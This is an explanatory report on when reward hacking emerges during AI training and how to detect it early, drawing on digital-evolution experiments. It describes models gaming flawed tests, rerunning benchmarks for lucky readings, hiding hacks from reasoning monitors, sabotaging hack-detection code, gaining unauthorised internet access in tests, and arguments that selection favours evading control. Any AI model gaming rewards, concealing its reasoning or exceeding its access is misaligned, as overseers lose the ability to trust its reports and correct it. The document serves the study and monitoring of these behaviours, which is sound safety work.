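In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the company Prime Intellect measured how long hacks of different starting frequencies take to spread. A small language model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. The last column below comes from the first equation, with a growth rate chosen to fit "midnight" and "forgotten".

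| Rewarded word | Starting frequency | Steps to reach 50% | Steps according to the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 |

The rarer words took much longer than the equation predicts. A likely reason is that the model produced only 128 outputs per step, so at first "Tuesday" would have turned up about once every five steps. The starting frequencies are also uncertain, because the three lowest match counts of just 1, 2 and 3 in 640 outputs. A count of 1 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%.

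Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The experiment doesn't support that for hacks much rarer than "Tuesday". A run of 100 steps produces 12,800 outputs, so a hack that occurs once in a million outputs would have about a 1% chance of appearing at all. But a long quiet period is still poor reassurance, because "Tuesday" went through one and had reached 47.7% by step 100, when it was still climbing.

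The visible task also affects how soon the hack appears. In another set of runs, the hidden reward was for the word "silver" and the visible task was to follow writing rules. The hack reached 50% after 38 steps in the run where the visible reward was stuck near zero, and after 47 and 51 steps in the two runs where it was at its maximum from the start. In the two runs where the model could still improve at the visible task, the hack took 58 and 77 steps. A visible reward that has stopped rising is therefore a plausible warning sign, but the hack reached 50% in all five runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often this sign would be a false alarm.

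The variance of the hidden reward within a group of outputs is less useful as a warning sign, because it peaked within two steps of the hack becoming dominant. It had to peak around then, since the variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50%.

A hack can also change parts of the output that the reward doesn't target. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, apparently because the model switched to a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest tale, changed almost nothing else. An observer who didn't know about the hidden reward might have noticed the first change but probably not the second.

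### Predicting when hacking will take over

In more realistic tasks, how often a model hacks at the start of training is, on its own, a poor predictor of when hacking becomes common. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with two known loopholes. The model could write its own version of the function that tests its code, or it could hard-code the answers to a few visible examples. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to produce hacks in half of their outputs. Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem also changed the time of onset. More attempts tended to make it earlier, as one would expect if the early delay depends on how soon rare hacks appear.

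Deng and colleagues built a simulator called SimHack to predict the onset of reward hacking before a run begins. For each problem, it tracks the probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other failure. It learns from earlier runs how a reward for a behaviour on one problem changes behaviour on all the others. A simulated hack can therefore spread to problems where the model has never tried it. The two-behaviour equation can't represent this spread.

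After fitting SimHack to ten runs of a small model, the researchers used it to predict eight unseen set-ups with a larger model:

| Method | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

The simulator predicted the onset better than real runs did, partly because the onset varies so much by chance. Even five complete runs gave a rough idea of when the next ones would go wrong.

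Deng and colleagues used SimHack's forecasts to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier. The researchers suggest that honest solutions become rare once only hard problems are left, so hacks face less competition.

SimHack forecasts when a known loophole will take over. It offers more lead time than any sign measured during training, but it needs earlier runs in which the same hacks happened and a detector that recognises them. A new kind of hack would be outside its categories. The reported scores also don't measure how often it would predict a takeover in a run that never has one.

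Another candidate sign is how closely a hack correlates with good work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a language model on scores from a judge model, with a bonus added for a planted feature such as self-praise or particular words. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings. In five of those six, use of the feature then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps.

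Using data from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers measured whether answers with the feature were more likely to be good. The stronger the association, the earlier hacking tended to begin. A plausible explanation is that rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. The rank correlation across the six runs is −0.83, but with so few runs, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong in either direction about 6% of the time. The comparison covers only settings where hacking emerged, so it can't show whether the sign would have distinguished them from the two where it didn't.

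In one run, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the cut-off, so the lead time of a warning at step 280 could range from 21 to 163 steps.

### Abrupt shifts in more capable agents

An influential earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), suggests that training smaller models first can fail to reveal a large model's hacks. The researchers trained agents in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and used a separate measure of what they wanted the agents to achieve. They varied capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agents' networks, by factors of 100 to 10,000.

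In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of these the change was abrupt. One traffic simulation rewarded agents for a high average speed, although the goal was short journeys. Agents with small networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed, because the cars already on the highway far outnumbered the merging cars, but it left the merging cars stuck.

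Pan and colleagues conclude that such shifts come with little warning, so extrapolating from visible trends won't catch every case. Their evidence is strongest for forecasts from smaller agents to larger ones. Most of their plots compare finished agents of different sizes, so they don't show whether the larger agents began stopping cars gradually during training. Someone watching a larger agent train might have seen the share of stopped cars rise, even though no smaller agent behaved this way.

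A larger model may produce a hack that a smaller one never does, which raises $p$ above zero, or it may carry out the hack more successfully, which raises $a$. The smaller model's reward may show no sign of either change. A strong correlation between the flawed reward and the true one does not rule out hacking either. Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations in most cases, including ones where hacking emerged.

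### What else changed when hacking took hold

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that a model's behaviour can change well beyond the tasks it hacks. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, either through extra training documents or through its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. One hack made a program exit early with a code that signalled success, so the tests never ran.

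When the model learned to reward hack, its scores on tests for deception, cooperation with malicious users and sabotage of safety research rose sharply at the same point in training. The researchers had not rewarded any of this behaviour. When they asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

If wider misbehaviour rises together with hacking, an alarm triggered only once hacking is common comes too late to warn of that misbehaviour. Counting rare early hacks might still give some warning. However, the study can't show how much warning this would give in an ordinary run, because the researchers had told the model about the hacks. If telling the model raised a hack's starting frequency from 0.001% to 0.1%, it would shorten the wait by 4.6 time units when $a=1$.

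Two training runs with identical hacking curves could produce very different models, because the hacking rate alone doesn't determine how much a model misbehaves elsewhere. When the model was told in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

### Asking the model about hacks before it uses them often

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a measure that rises before hacking does. They trained language models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that the models could cheat in three ways. At regular intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the answers. The precursor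 score was the share of hacked solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to judge correctness well |
| 47 | It began to predict what the tests would accept |
| 103 | It began to explain how a hack could pass |
| 124 | The precursor score passed 0.35 |
| 164 | At least 25% of outputs were hacks in two checks in a row |

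The lead time was therefore about 40 steps. The precursor score also gave information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high.

These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because all 200 checkpoints in that comparison came from before hacking began. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, though they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds.

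In a later experiment, the researchers switched one copy of the model to a complete set of tests at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% of outputs to 3%, but the precursor score stayed at about 0.73, so an alarm based on the score would have stayed on even though the model had mostly stopped hacking.

Whether that alarm was false depends on what it is meant to predict. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Beigi and colleagues see this as consistent with the better tests having suppressed the ability to hack without removing it. The equation suggests that a higher starting rate could also explain at least part of the speed. Hacking restarted from 3%, but it may originally have been far rarer. With the same reward advantage, going from 0.01% to 25% would take 3.4 times as long as going from 3%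 to 25%.

The precursor score may not have been the earliest available sign. In an example from step 40, 84 steps before the score passed its threshold, the model submitted an object designed to test as equal to anything the tests compared it with. The model's reasoning at the time treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, its reasoning described the same trick as one that didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

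EleutherAI, a research group, also found that early exploits often look accidental. Its researchers trained a model directly on examples of exploits, without reinforcement learning, and tested it on different kinds of exploit. The exploit rate rose from about 0.03% to 61%. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning that led to 62.5% of exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, that share had fallen to about 17%. A monitor that looks for stated intent could therefore miss many of the first cases, which offer the most lead time.

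Some kinds of exploit didn't appear until checkpoint 25 or later, but together they reached 44% by checkpoint 228. The researchers looked for exploits that were still too rare to count by starting the model's reasoning with words likely to lead to one, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. The estimates were far too low, at first by a factor of about 100,000. But their trend over the first few checkpoints correctly separated the six cases in which an exploit later became common from the ten in which it didn't.

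EleutherAI acknowledges that the test behind that perfect result was too easy, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that the researchers hadn't trained on exploits at all. In practice, a warning sign would have to distinguish between runs that all involve some reward hacking.

### When hacks disappear from the written reasoning

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning its hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

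The model discussed shortcuts less openly, using hacking-related terms 61% less often, but its solutions showed 26% more of the characteristics associated with hacking. The share of hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An observer who relied on the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving, while hacking probably became more common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacks, since the ordinary reward could have made them more frequent anyway.

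If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while the number of openly mentioned ones fell by about 10%. Even a monitor that caught every openly mentioned hack would then have recorded a slight decline in hacking.

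## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI training

In most of the cases so far, something relevant changed before the new ability appeared, but the score usually didn't show it. The table compares nine of them.

| Case | What built up beforehand | How the ability appeared | How fast it spread | Available sign | Did anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last block of the bit strings | Neutral changes in that block | Usually one bit flip | Under 30 generations, after a plateau of about 100 | Strings one flip from the answer | No |
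| EQU in Avida | Simpler functions and their code | One mutation | About 6 generations to reach half, by estimate | Number of simpler functions | Yes, but with no published figures for failed runs |
| Learning in Avida | Potentiation, often mostly in one step | 8 to 91 steps after that rise | Not reported | Success rate of replays | Only afterwards |
| Self-copying programs from random code | A changed mix of bytes | At about epoch 2,354 in one run | About 16 epochs to reach half, if numbers double each epoch | Mix of bytes, or a direct test for copying | Yes, in later experiments |
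| Parasites in Tierra | Supply of hosts | One bit flip | Not reported | Mutants tested beside a host | No |
| Evading a test in Avida | Not recorded | Not recorded | Replication rates rose after a steady start | Programs that failed the test but had offspring | No |
| Q*bert bug | Not recorded | Score near a million in one game | 8 of 30 games by the end | Top scores of the altered copies | No published log |
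| Removed markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Nothing known | One edit | Not reported | The edit itself | Logged, but nothing checked it |
| Reward hacking on flawed tests | Ability to explain how a hack could pass | Isolated hacks by step 40 | 25% of outputs by step 164 | Precursor score, about 40 steps earlier | Yes |

In most of these cases the ability appears abruptly, partly because a single program either has it or lacks it. The cases differ more in how much had to be in place first. The first program to perform EQU depended on 26 instructions that had evolved earlier in its lineage, while a parasite in Tierra needed only a host within reach. Reward hacking looks more gradual because one model produces many different outputs, so a hack can appear in 1% of them before it appears in 50%.

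Most of the useful signs were specific to one ability, so an observer had to know what to look for. General measurements such as diversity, high-order entropy and the best score either changed late or were likely to give many false alarms. Replays are an exception, but they require a lot of computation.

Researchers mostly wrote about these cases because something had happened, so they are not a random sample. Some experiments included many runs without a jump, but none of the nine cases provides a false-alarm rate for the sign in the table.

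### How much abruptness comes from all-or-nothing scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose an answer consists of 20 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model writes, and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time answers 1.2% of questions correctly. At 90% per token it answers 12%, and at 99% it answers 82%.

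This effect was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022, Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small language models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness might be an artifact of the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that exact-match accuracy can jump as models grow while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

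Later research suggests that metrics are only part of the explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two clusters, failures and successes. The share of successes changed continuously with size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump. The clusters also appeared in continuous measures of loss.

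Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 25%. If 10%, 50% and 90% of runs succeed at three model sizes, the average score rises from 32% to 58% to 84%. One run at each size could easily give 25%, 25% and 90%.

The share of successful runs is closely related to potentiation. Zhao and colleagues found that the two clusters can form at model sizes well below the size at which most runs succeed. Training several copies of a smaller model could therefore give a warning.

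Doing this for a large language model would be expensive. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a cheaper approach that Zhao and colleagues used in their language experiments. They took existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training from 80 random seeds. This approach shows how much chance matters when a model relearns those layers, but results could vary more or less if the whole model were trained from scratch.

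### Smoothing the measurement and smoothing the reward

Unlike a smoother measurement, which only changes what an observer can see, a smoother reward changes what the system learns. In the bit strings, counting correct bits would be a smoother measurement than counting correct blocks, but the count would not rise steadily during the plateau because the unfinished block drifts at random, with about five of its ten bits correct on average. If the experimenter rewarded each correct bit, selection would push the count up and the plateau would largely disappear.

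In reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing scoring can hide progress and also weaken the signal that drives it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a small transformer that must apply $L$ operations in the right order. It already knows how to perform each operation and has to learn which one comes next. It earns a reward only if the final answer is correct. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. If there are many possible states and the other wrong choices are unlikely enough, then approximately

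$$\text{reward} \approx \Delta^L, \qquad \text{learning signal} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The table compares problems of 5 and 35 steps at the same values of $\Delta$, leaving out constant factors in the learning signal.

| $\Delta$ | Reward, 5 steps | Signal, 5 steps | Reward, 35 steps | Signal, 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.016 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.066 | 0.04% | 0.00008 |
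| 0.95 | 77% | 0.039 | 17% | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.010 | 70% | 0.007 |

At $\Delta = 0.8$, the model still earns almost no reward on the long problems, and their learning signal is about 800 times weaker than for the short ones. Training on short problems can keep improving the shared skill until the long problems become learnable. In practice the long problems lag even further behind, because the model's attention has more operations to choose from, which lowers $\Delta$.

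Huang and colleagues proved that large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus and quick rises, while small gaps allow steady progress from one level to the next. They tested this by training language models to multiply whole numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers.

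When the researchers trained the model on every length from three to nine digits, it improved on each length soon after the one before. When they used only three, six and nine digits, the model plateaued for a long time before improving on the next length, and its performance on the hardest length stayed at zero throughout.

An observer could look for warning signs by testing a model on problems of intermediate length, without adding them to the training data. Models that trained on one length often improved at neighbouring lengths too, so success at four and five digits might show progress towards six. The test would need enough problems, because a model that gets none of 200 right could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5%.

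Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write programs in an unfamiliar puzzle language. The model had solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward did not help. The researchers then smoothed the reward by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

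The researchers then took a model from this warm-up and switched it back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose suddenly, eventually reaching almost 100%. Partial credit had made the jump possible, but the jump was still sudden. Because the model wrote 768 programs per step, a success rate of 0.5% would have meant about four complete solutions per step. Counting those solutions would have been more informative than watching a curve that looked flat.

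A rising partial score did not reliably predict the full ability. On a harder family of puzzles, the score also rose modestly during the warm-up, but the model never produced a complete solution. Partial credit made little difference in the polynomial experiment by Cicala and colleagues, whereas in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, EQU evolved only when simpler functions were rewarded.

Rewarding intermediate work seems to help when that work is useful for the full task. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate courses of similar difficulty. One trained the model to recognise patterns in coloured tape, and the model then mastered the related target task. The other trained it to treat the colours as digits and compare numbers, and the model made little progress on the target. An observer who compared only the courses' difficulty would have expected similar results.

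### Two explanations of plateaus in gradient training

In the bit strings, the expected wait for a rise stays the same however long the plateau has lasted. The theory of Huang and colleagues implies that in reinforcement learning the expected wait gets shorter, because the shared skill keeps improving during the plateau. Measuring that skill could show roughly how close the rise is.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation closer to valley crossing in evolution. Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples after a long period in which a neural network has done well only on its training data. According to the paper, a penalty on large weights can create a barrier between a poor solution and a better one, and the noise in training eventually carries the network across. If $B$ is the number of examples per update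 and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the escape time $\tau$ satisfies

$$\ln\tau \propto \frac{B}{\eta}.$$

If this held exactly, doubling the number of examples per update would lengthen a wait of 1,000 steps to a million. The theory comes from a simplified linear network and has preliminary support from nonlinear ones, so it might not hold for large language models.

The two explanations have different consequences for warnings, and replays like those Ferguson and Ofria used could test which one holds. If training has to build up a hidden skill, runs restarted late in the plateau should improve sooner than runs restarted early. If improvement depends on a lucky escape from the plateau, early and late restarts should take about equally long on average.

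### When evolution and gradient descent behave alike

In one simple case, evolution and gradient descent are almost the same process. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, considered a single network. At each step, the computer adds a small random number to every weight. It keeps the change if the loss falls or stays the same, and sometimes keeps it if the loss rises. If the mutations are very small, the weights $x$ follow

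$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla U(x) + \text{noise},$$

where $U$ is the loss, $\sigma$ is the size of the mutations and $\beta$ sets how strictly the rule rejects harmful changes. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$ and added noise. The noise averages out over many runs, and no population is necessary. Where the loss is flat, only the noise remains, and the network drifts as a population does under neutral mutations.

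The result doesn't cover most of the evolutionary experiments in the table. The proof requires small changes, but a single mutation in Avida can halve fitness or quadruple it. The Q*bert experiment is a closer match because it moved one network towards an average of its best altered copies. That network still found an exploit that was hard to foresee.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covers many more methods with one equation:

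$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi.$$

The change in the parameters $\theta$ depends on the slope of performance $f$, a matrix $M$ that scales movement in each direction, a bias $b$ such as momentum, and noise $\xi$. In natural selection, $M$ describes the variation already in the population, so selection can't move a population in a direction where its members don't vary. In plain gradient descent, $M$ scales every direction equally, so the model can move in any direction where performance has a slope.

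Frank calls this a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. So the fact that both methods fit it doesn't show that their plateaus have similar lengths or that the same warning signs work for both.

### What carries over to AI training

The evidence from digital evolution applies best to reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. If no attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce, much as selection can't favour a mutant that has never existed. More attempts make a first success more likely, as a larger population does in evolution. Imperfect scoring rewards exploits in both reinforcement learning and digital evolution.

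The comparison between digital evolution and AI training weakens once some of a model's attempts succeed. Each gradient update then combines information from many attempts and adjusts all the weights in a direction likely to raise the reward. Training can therefore build a skill steadily, whereas blind mutations would mostly be harmful or neutral. As a result, researchers have a better chance of finding a useful internal measurement than they had during the bit strings' plateaus.

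Pretraining is another large difference. The first programs in Avida could only copy themselves, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text that may include descriptions of the exploit. A hack may therefore start at a frequency that random search would take a very long time to reach, which leaves less time for a warning. However, an experimenter can ask a language model how a hack would pass the tests, which was not possible with an Avida program.

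A training run also usually has one current model instead of a population of competing programs. The model's outputs vary, so their frequencies can rise and fall like those of genotypes. But an update for one problem can change the model's behaviour on all the others, and old variants don't survive alongside new ones unless the developer saves them. Evidence from lineages is therefore harder to apply to a single model than evidence about how often a behaviour occurs.

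### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, draws on decades of digital evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

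They don't consider breeding safe either. Farmers selected animals for traits that made them easy to control, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises another of their arguments, that unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favours traits that help AI evade it.

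The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is much further away. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had presented the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that people chose the benchmarks that determine which of its agents reproduce. Boudry also argues that selection by many different users is still breeding, as it was when thousands of farmers bred dogs and crops. Chess programs became far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control.

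Boudry published a condensed version in PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but argue that it makes a move to an ecosystem possible. Given the stakes, they want regulation before the danger is obvious.

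In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. He also objects that the precautionary principle tends to ignore a technology's benefits. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree more about how urgent the threat is than about the ban.

### Which of their premises digital evolution tests

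Ofria's experiment in Avida directly supports the claim that imperfect control selects for evasion. It also shows that control can improve, since Ofria eventually found a method that the programs did not evade.

The recorded exploits count against any assumption that breeders get what they want. People chose the scores for Sims's creatures, GenProg's repairs and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, and selection still favoured behaviour that nobody wanted. Boudry treats reward hacking as a familiar problem and mainly argues against the idea that breeding will produce selfish, power-seeking AI, and none of these exploits shows that it would.

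Boudry's argument about deception is weaker for training than for deployment. He says a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its success doesn't affect whether it spreads. During reinforcement learning, however, outputs that fool the scorer become more frequent, so selection can favour deceptive behaviour even if the model as a whole has no interest in surviving.

Tierra supports the claim that open competition can produce parasites. They typically appeared within about ten generations, each of which took roughly 300,000 instructions. Boudry suggests that a desire for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. Tierra doesn't contradict that, because its programs could copy themselves from the start and parasitism required no desires, but it does show that harmful exploitation can evolve much sooner. However, Tierra let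 every program run its neighbours' code, so it can't show how likely parasites are in a system with stronger barriers.

Boudry also expects arms races to continue without a permanent winner. Parasites sometimes died out in both Tierra and Avida, but these exceptions are not the kind that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear.

The record provides much less evidence on whether selecting for intelligence makes AI harder to control. Pan and colleagues often found that more capable agents did worse on the true objective. But that is evidence about flawed rewards, and none of the agents was trying to escape anyone's control.

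Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a more practical way to tell whether an AI system can evolve. They would check for five properties:

- it can start new copies of itself;
- changes to its prompts, memory, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions;
- something produces variation;
- something selects among the variants;
- it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

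An ordinary reinforcement learning run has variation, selection and changes that persist in the weights, so the evidence about exploits already applies to it. Models don't normally copy themselves, but if AI agents began to do so and compete for resources, the evidence about parasites would become much more relevant.

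## Monitoring a training run that relies on selection

People who supervise reinforcement learning can look for a new behaviour when it becomes likely, when it first occurs or while it spreads. Different methods suit each stage.

| Stage | Method | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentiation | Tests of component skills | A few dozen attempts per skill at each check | Someone has to know the components |
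| Potentiation | Restarts from saved checkpoints | Many partial training runs | Affordable at only a few points for large models |
| Potentiation | Internal measures | Labelled examples, or a detailed study of the network | Training can change what the measure relies on |
| Appearance | Sampling for rare behaviour | Hundreds to tens of thousands of outputs to inspect | Misses whatever the detector doesn't recognise |
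| Appearance | Inspecting implausibly good scores | Low, because few outputs qualify | Misses exploits with ordinary scores |
| Spread | Frequent evaluations | Repeated tests throughout the run | Leaves little time to respond |

### Before the behaviour occurs

Component skills take fewer attempts to detect than the whole behaviour because they appear more often. If an exploit needs three skills and the model manages each independently 20% of the time, it manages all three 0.8% of the time. A developer would need 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the whole exploit at least once, but only 14 for the same chance of seeing a given skill. However, a model that has some of the skills may still never combine them, as happened on the harder puzzles that Sun and colleagues tried.

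Restarting training from saved checkpoints applies the replay method and doesn't require a list of components. Each copy gets fresh random numbers, which for a language model should also change the order of the problems. The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's record of recent updates as well as the weights, or the copies won't resume from the same state.

Ten restarts can separate a high risk from a low one. An alarm set to go off when at least three of the ten copies develop the behaviour will go off 95% of the time if potentiation is 50%, and 7% of the time if it is 10%. Rarer outcomes need far more copies, and a 1% outcome requires 299.

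The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues recorded took about 9,000 hours on A100 chips, or 28 hours each. Their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. At that rate, 299 full runs would take about 8,300 hours. Shorter restarts use less compute. Ten restarts that each cover a tenth of the run use as much compute as the original run, but doing this at ten checkpoints uses ten times as much. For a large model, a developer would probably have to limit restarts to a few risky moments, such as the introduction of a new set of problems.

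Ferguson and Lalejini recommend testing widely spaced checkpoints first, as in the Avida replays. This could miss a rise that reverses between tested checkpoints. They also describe "engineered" replays, which alter the starting point or the settings to isolate a cause. A developer could restart from the same checkpoint with and without a suspect set of problems to see whether those problems make an exploit more likely.

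*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, describes a well-known internal measure. They trained a small transformer on addition in which totals wrap around to zero at 113, as hours do on a clock. The network showed the late jump typical of grokking. The researchers analyzed the finished network and found that it represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They then checked earlier checkpoints and found that the network's use of those frequencies had grown gradually before the jump.

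That is good evidence that a hidden skill can build up during a plateau, but it would not have worked as a live warning in that run, because the researchers identified the frequencies by studying the finished network.

More recent monitors learn to recognise a behaviour from examples. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts during the model's later training and checked them for internal features associated with reward hacking, deception and other concepts. This method is easier to apply to a large model than the grokking measure, but a feature that responds to hacking mostly helps to detect hacks that already occur and doesn't measure how close the model is to its first hack.

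### Finding the first cases

If a share $p$ of outputs contains a behaviour, the number of independent samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A detector that recognises only half of the cases roughly doubles the number.

| Share of outputs with the behaviour | Samples needed with a perfect detector | Samples needed if the detector misses half |
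|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

A developer therefore needs to know how much the detector misses. The UK's AI Security Institute tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. This is sensible because those examples may be easier to recognise than other cases.

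False alarms add to the work of monitoring, because a person or another model has to review every flagged output. If 0.1% of 2,995 outputs are harmful, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs would produce about 150 false alarms, compared with about three real cases.

Training produces plenty of outputs to inspect, but attempts at the same problem aren't independent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per training step. If a hack has an independent 1% chance of occurring in each attempt, a step has a 92% chance of including it. But if the hack works on only 1% of problems and the model uses it every time on those, the chance falls to 15%. Sampling more problems therefore helps more in finding such a hack than sampling more attempts at each one.

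A search for very rare behaviour has to be very large or well targeted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three of them. The scan did not include another set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August.

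Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. If each incident was a single transcript, a random sample would have needed to include 53% of all the transcripts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one of the four. The targeted search found all four with a close review of only 2%. The search could be this narrow because internet access leaves a recognisable trace, which a new kind of exploit may not.

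High scores are a good place to start checking, because reinforcement learning is about to make whatever produced them more common. *Reward Hacking*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes the model repeating a measurement on unchanged code to get a good reading by chance. Its notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". If the readings follow a bell curve, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one. Measuring the high-scoring code again would expose this.

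With a pass-or-fail reward, an exploit gets the same score as a correct solution, so the developer can't spot exploits by looking for implausible scores. The developer then needs a second test, or tasks that nobody can solve honestly, where any pass is an exploit. AISI ran an impossible task by accident when it misconfigured a security test. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. A developer who used impossible tasks on purpose would have to keep them out of the rewarded training set, since rewarding a pass would reinforce the exploit.

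### Checking often enough to see the spread

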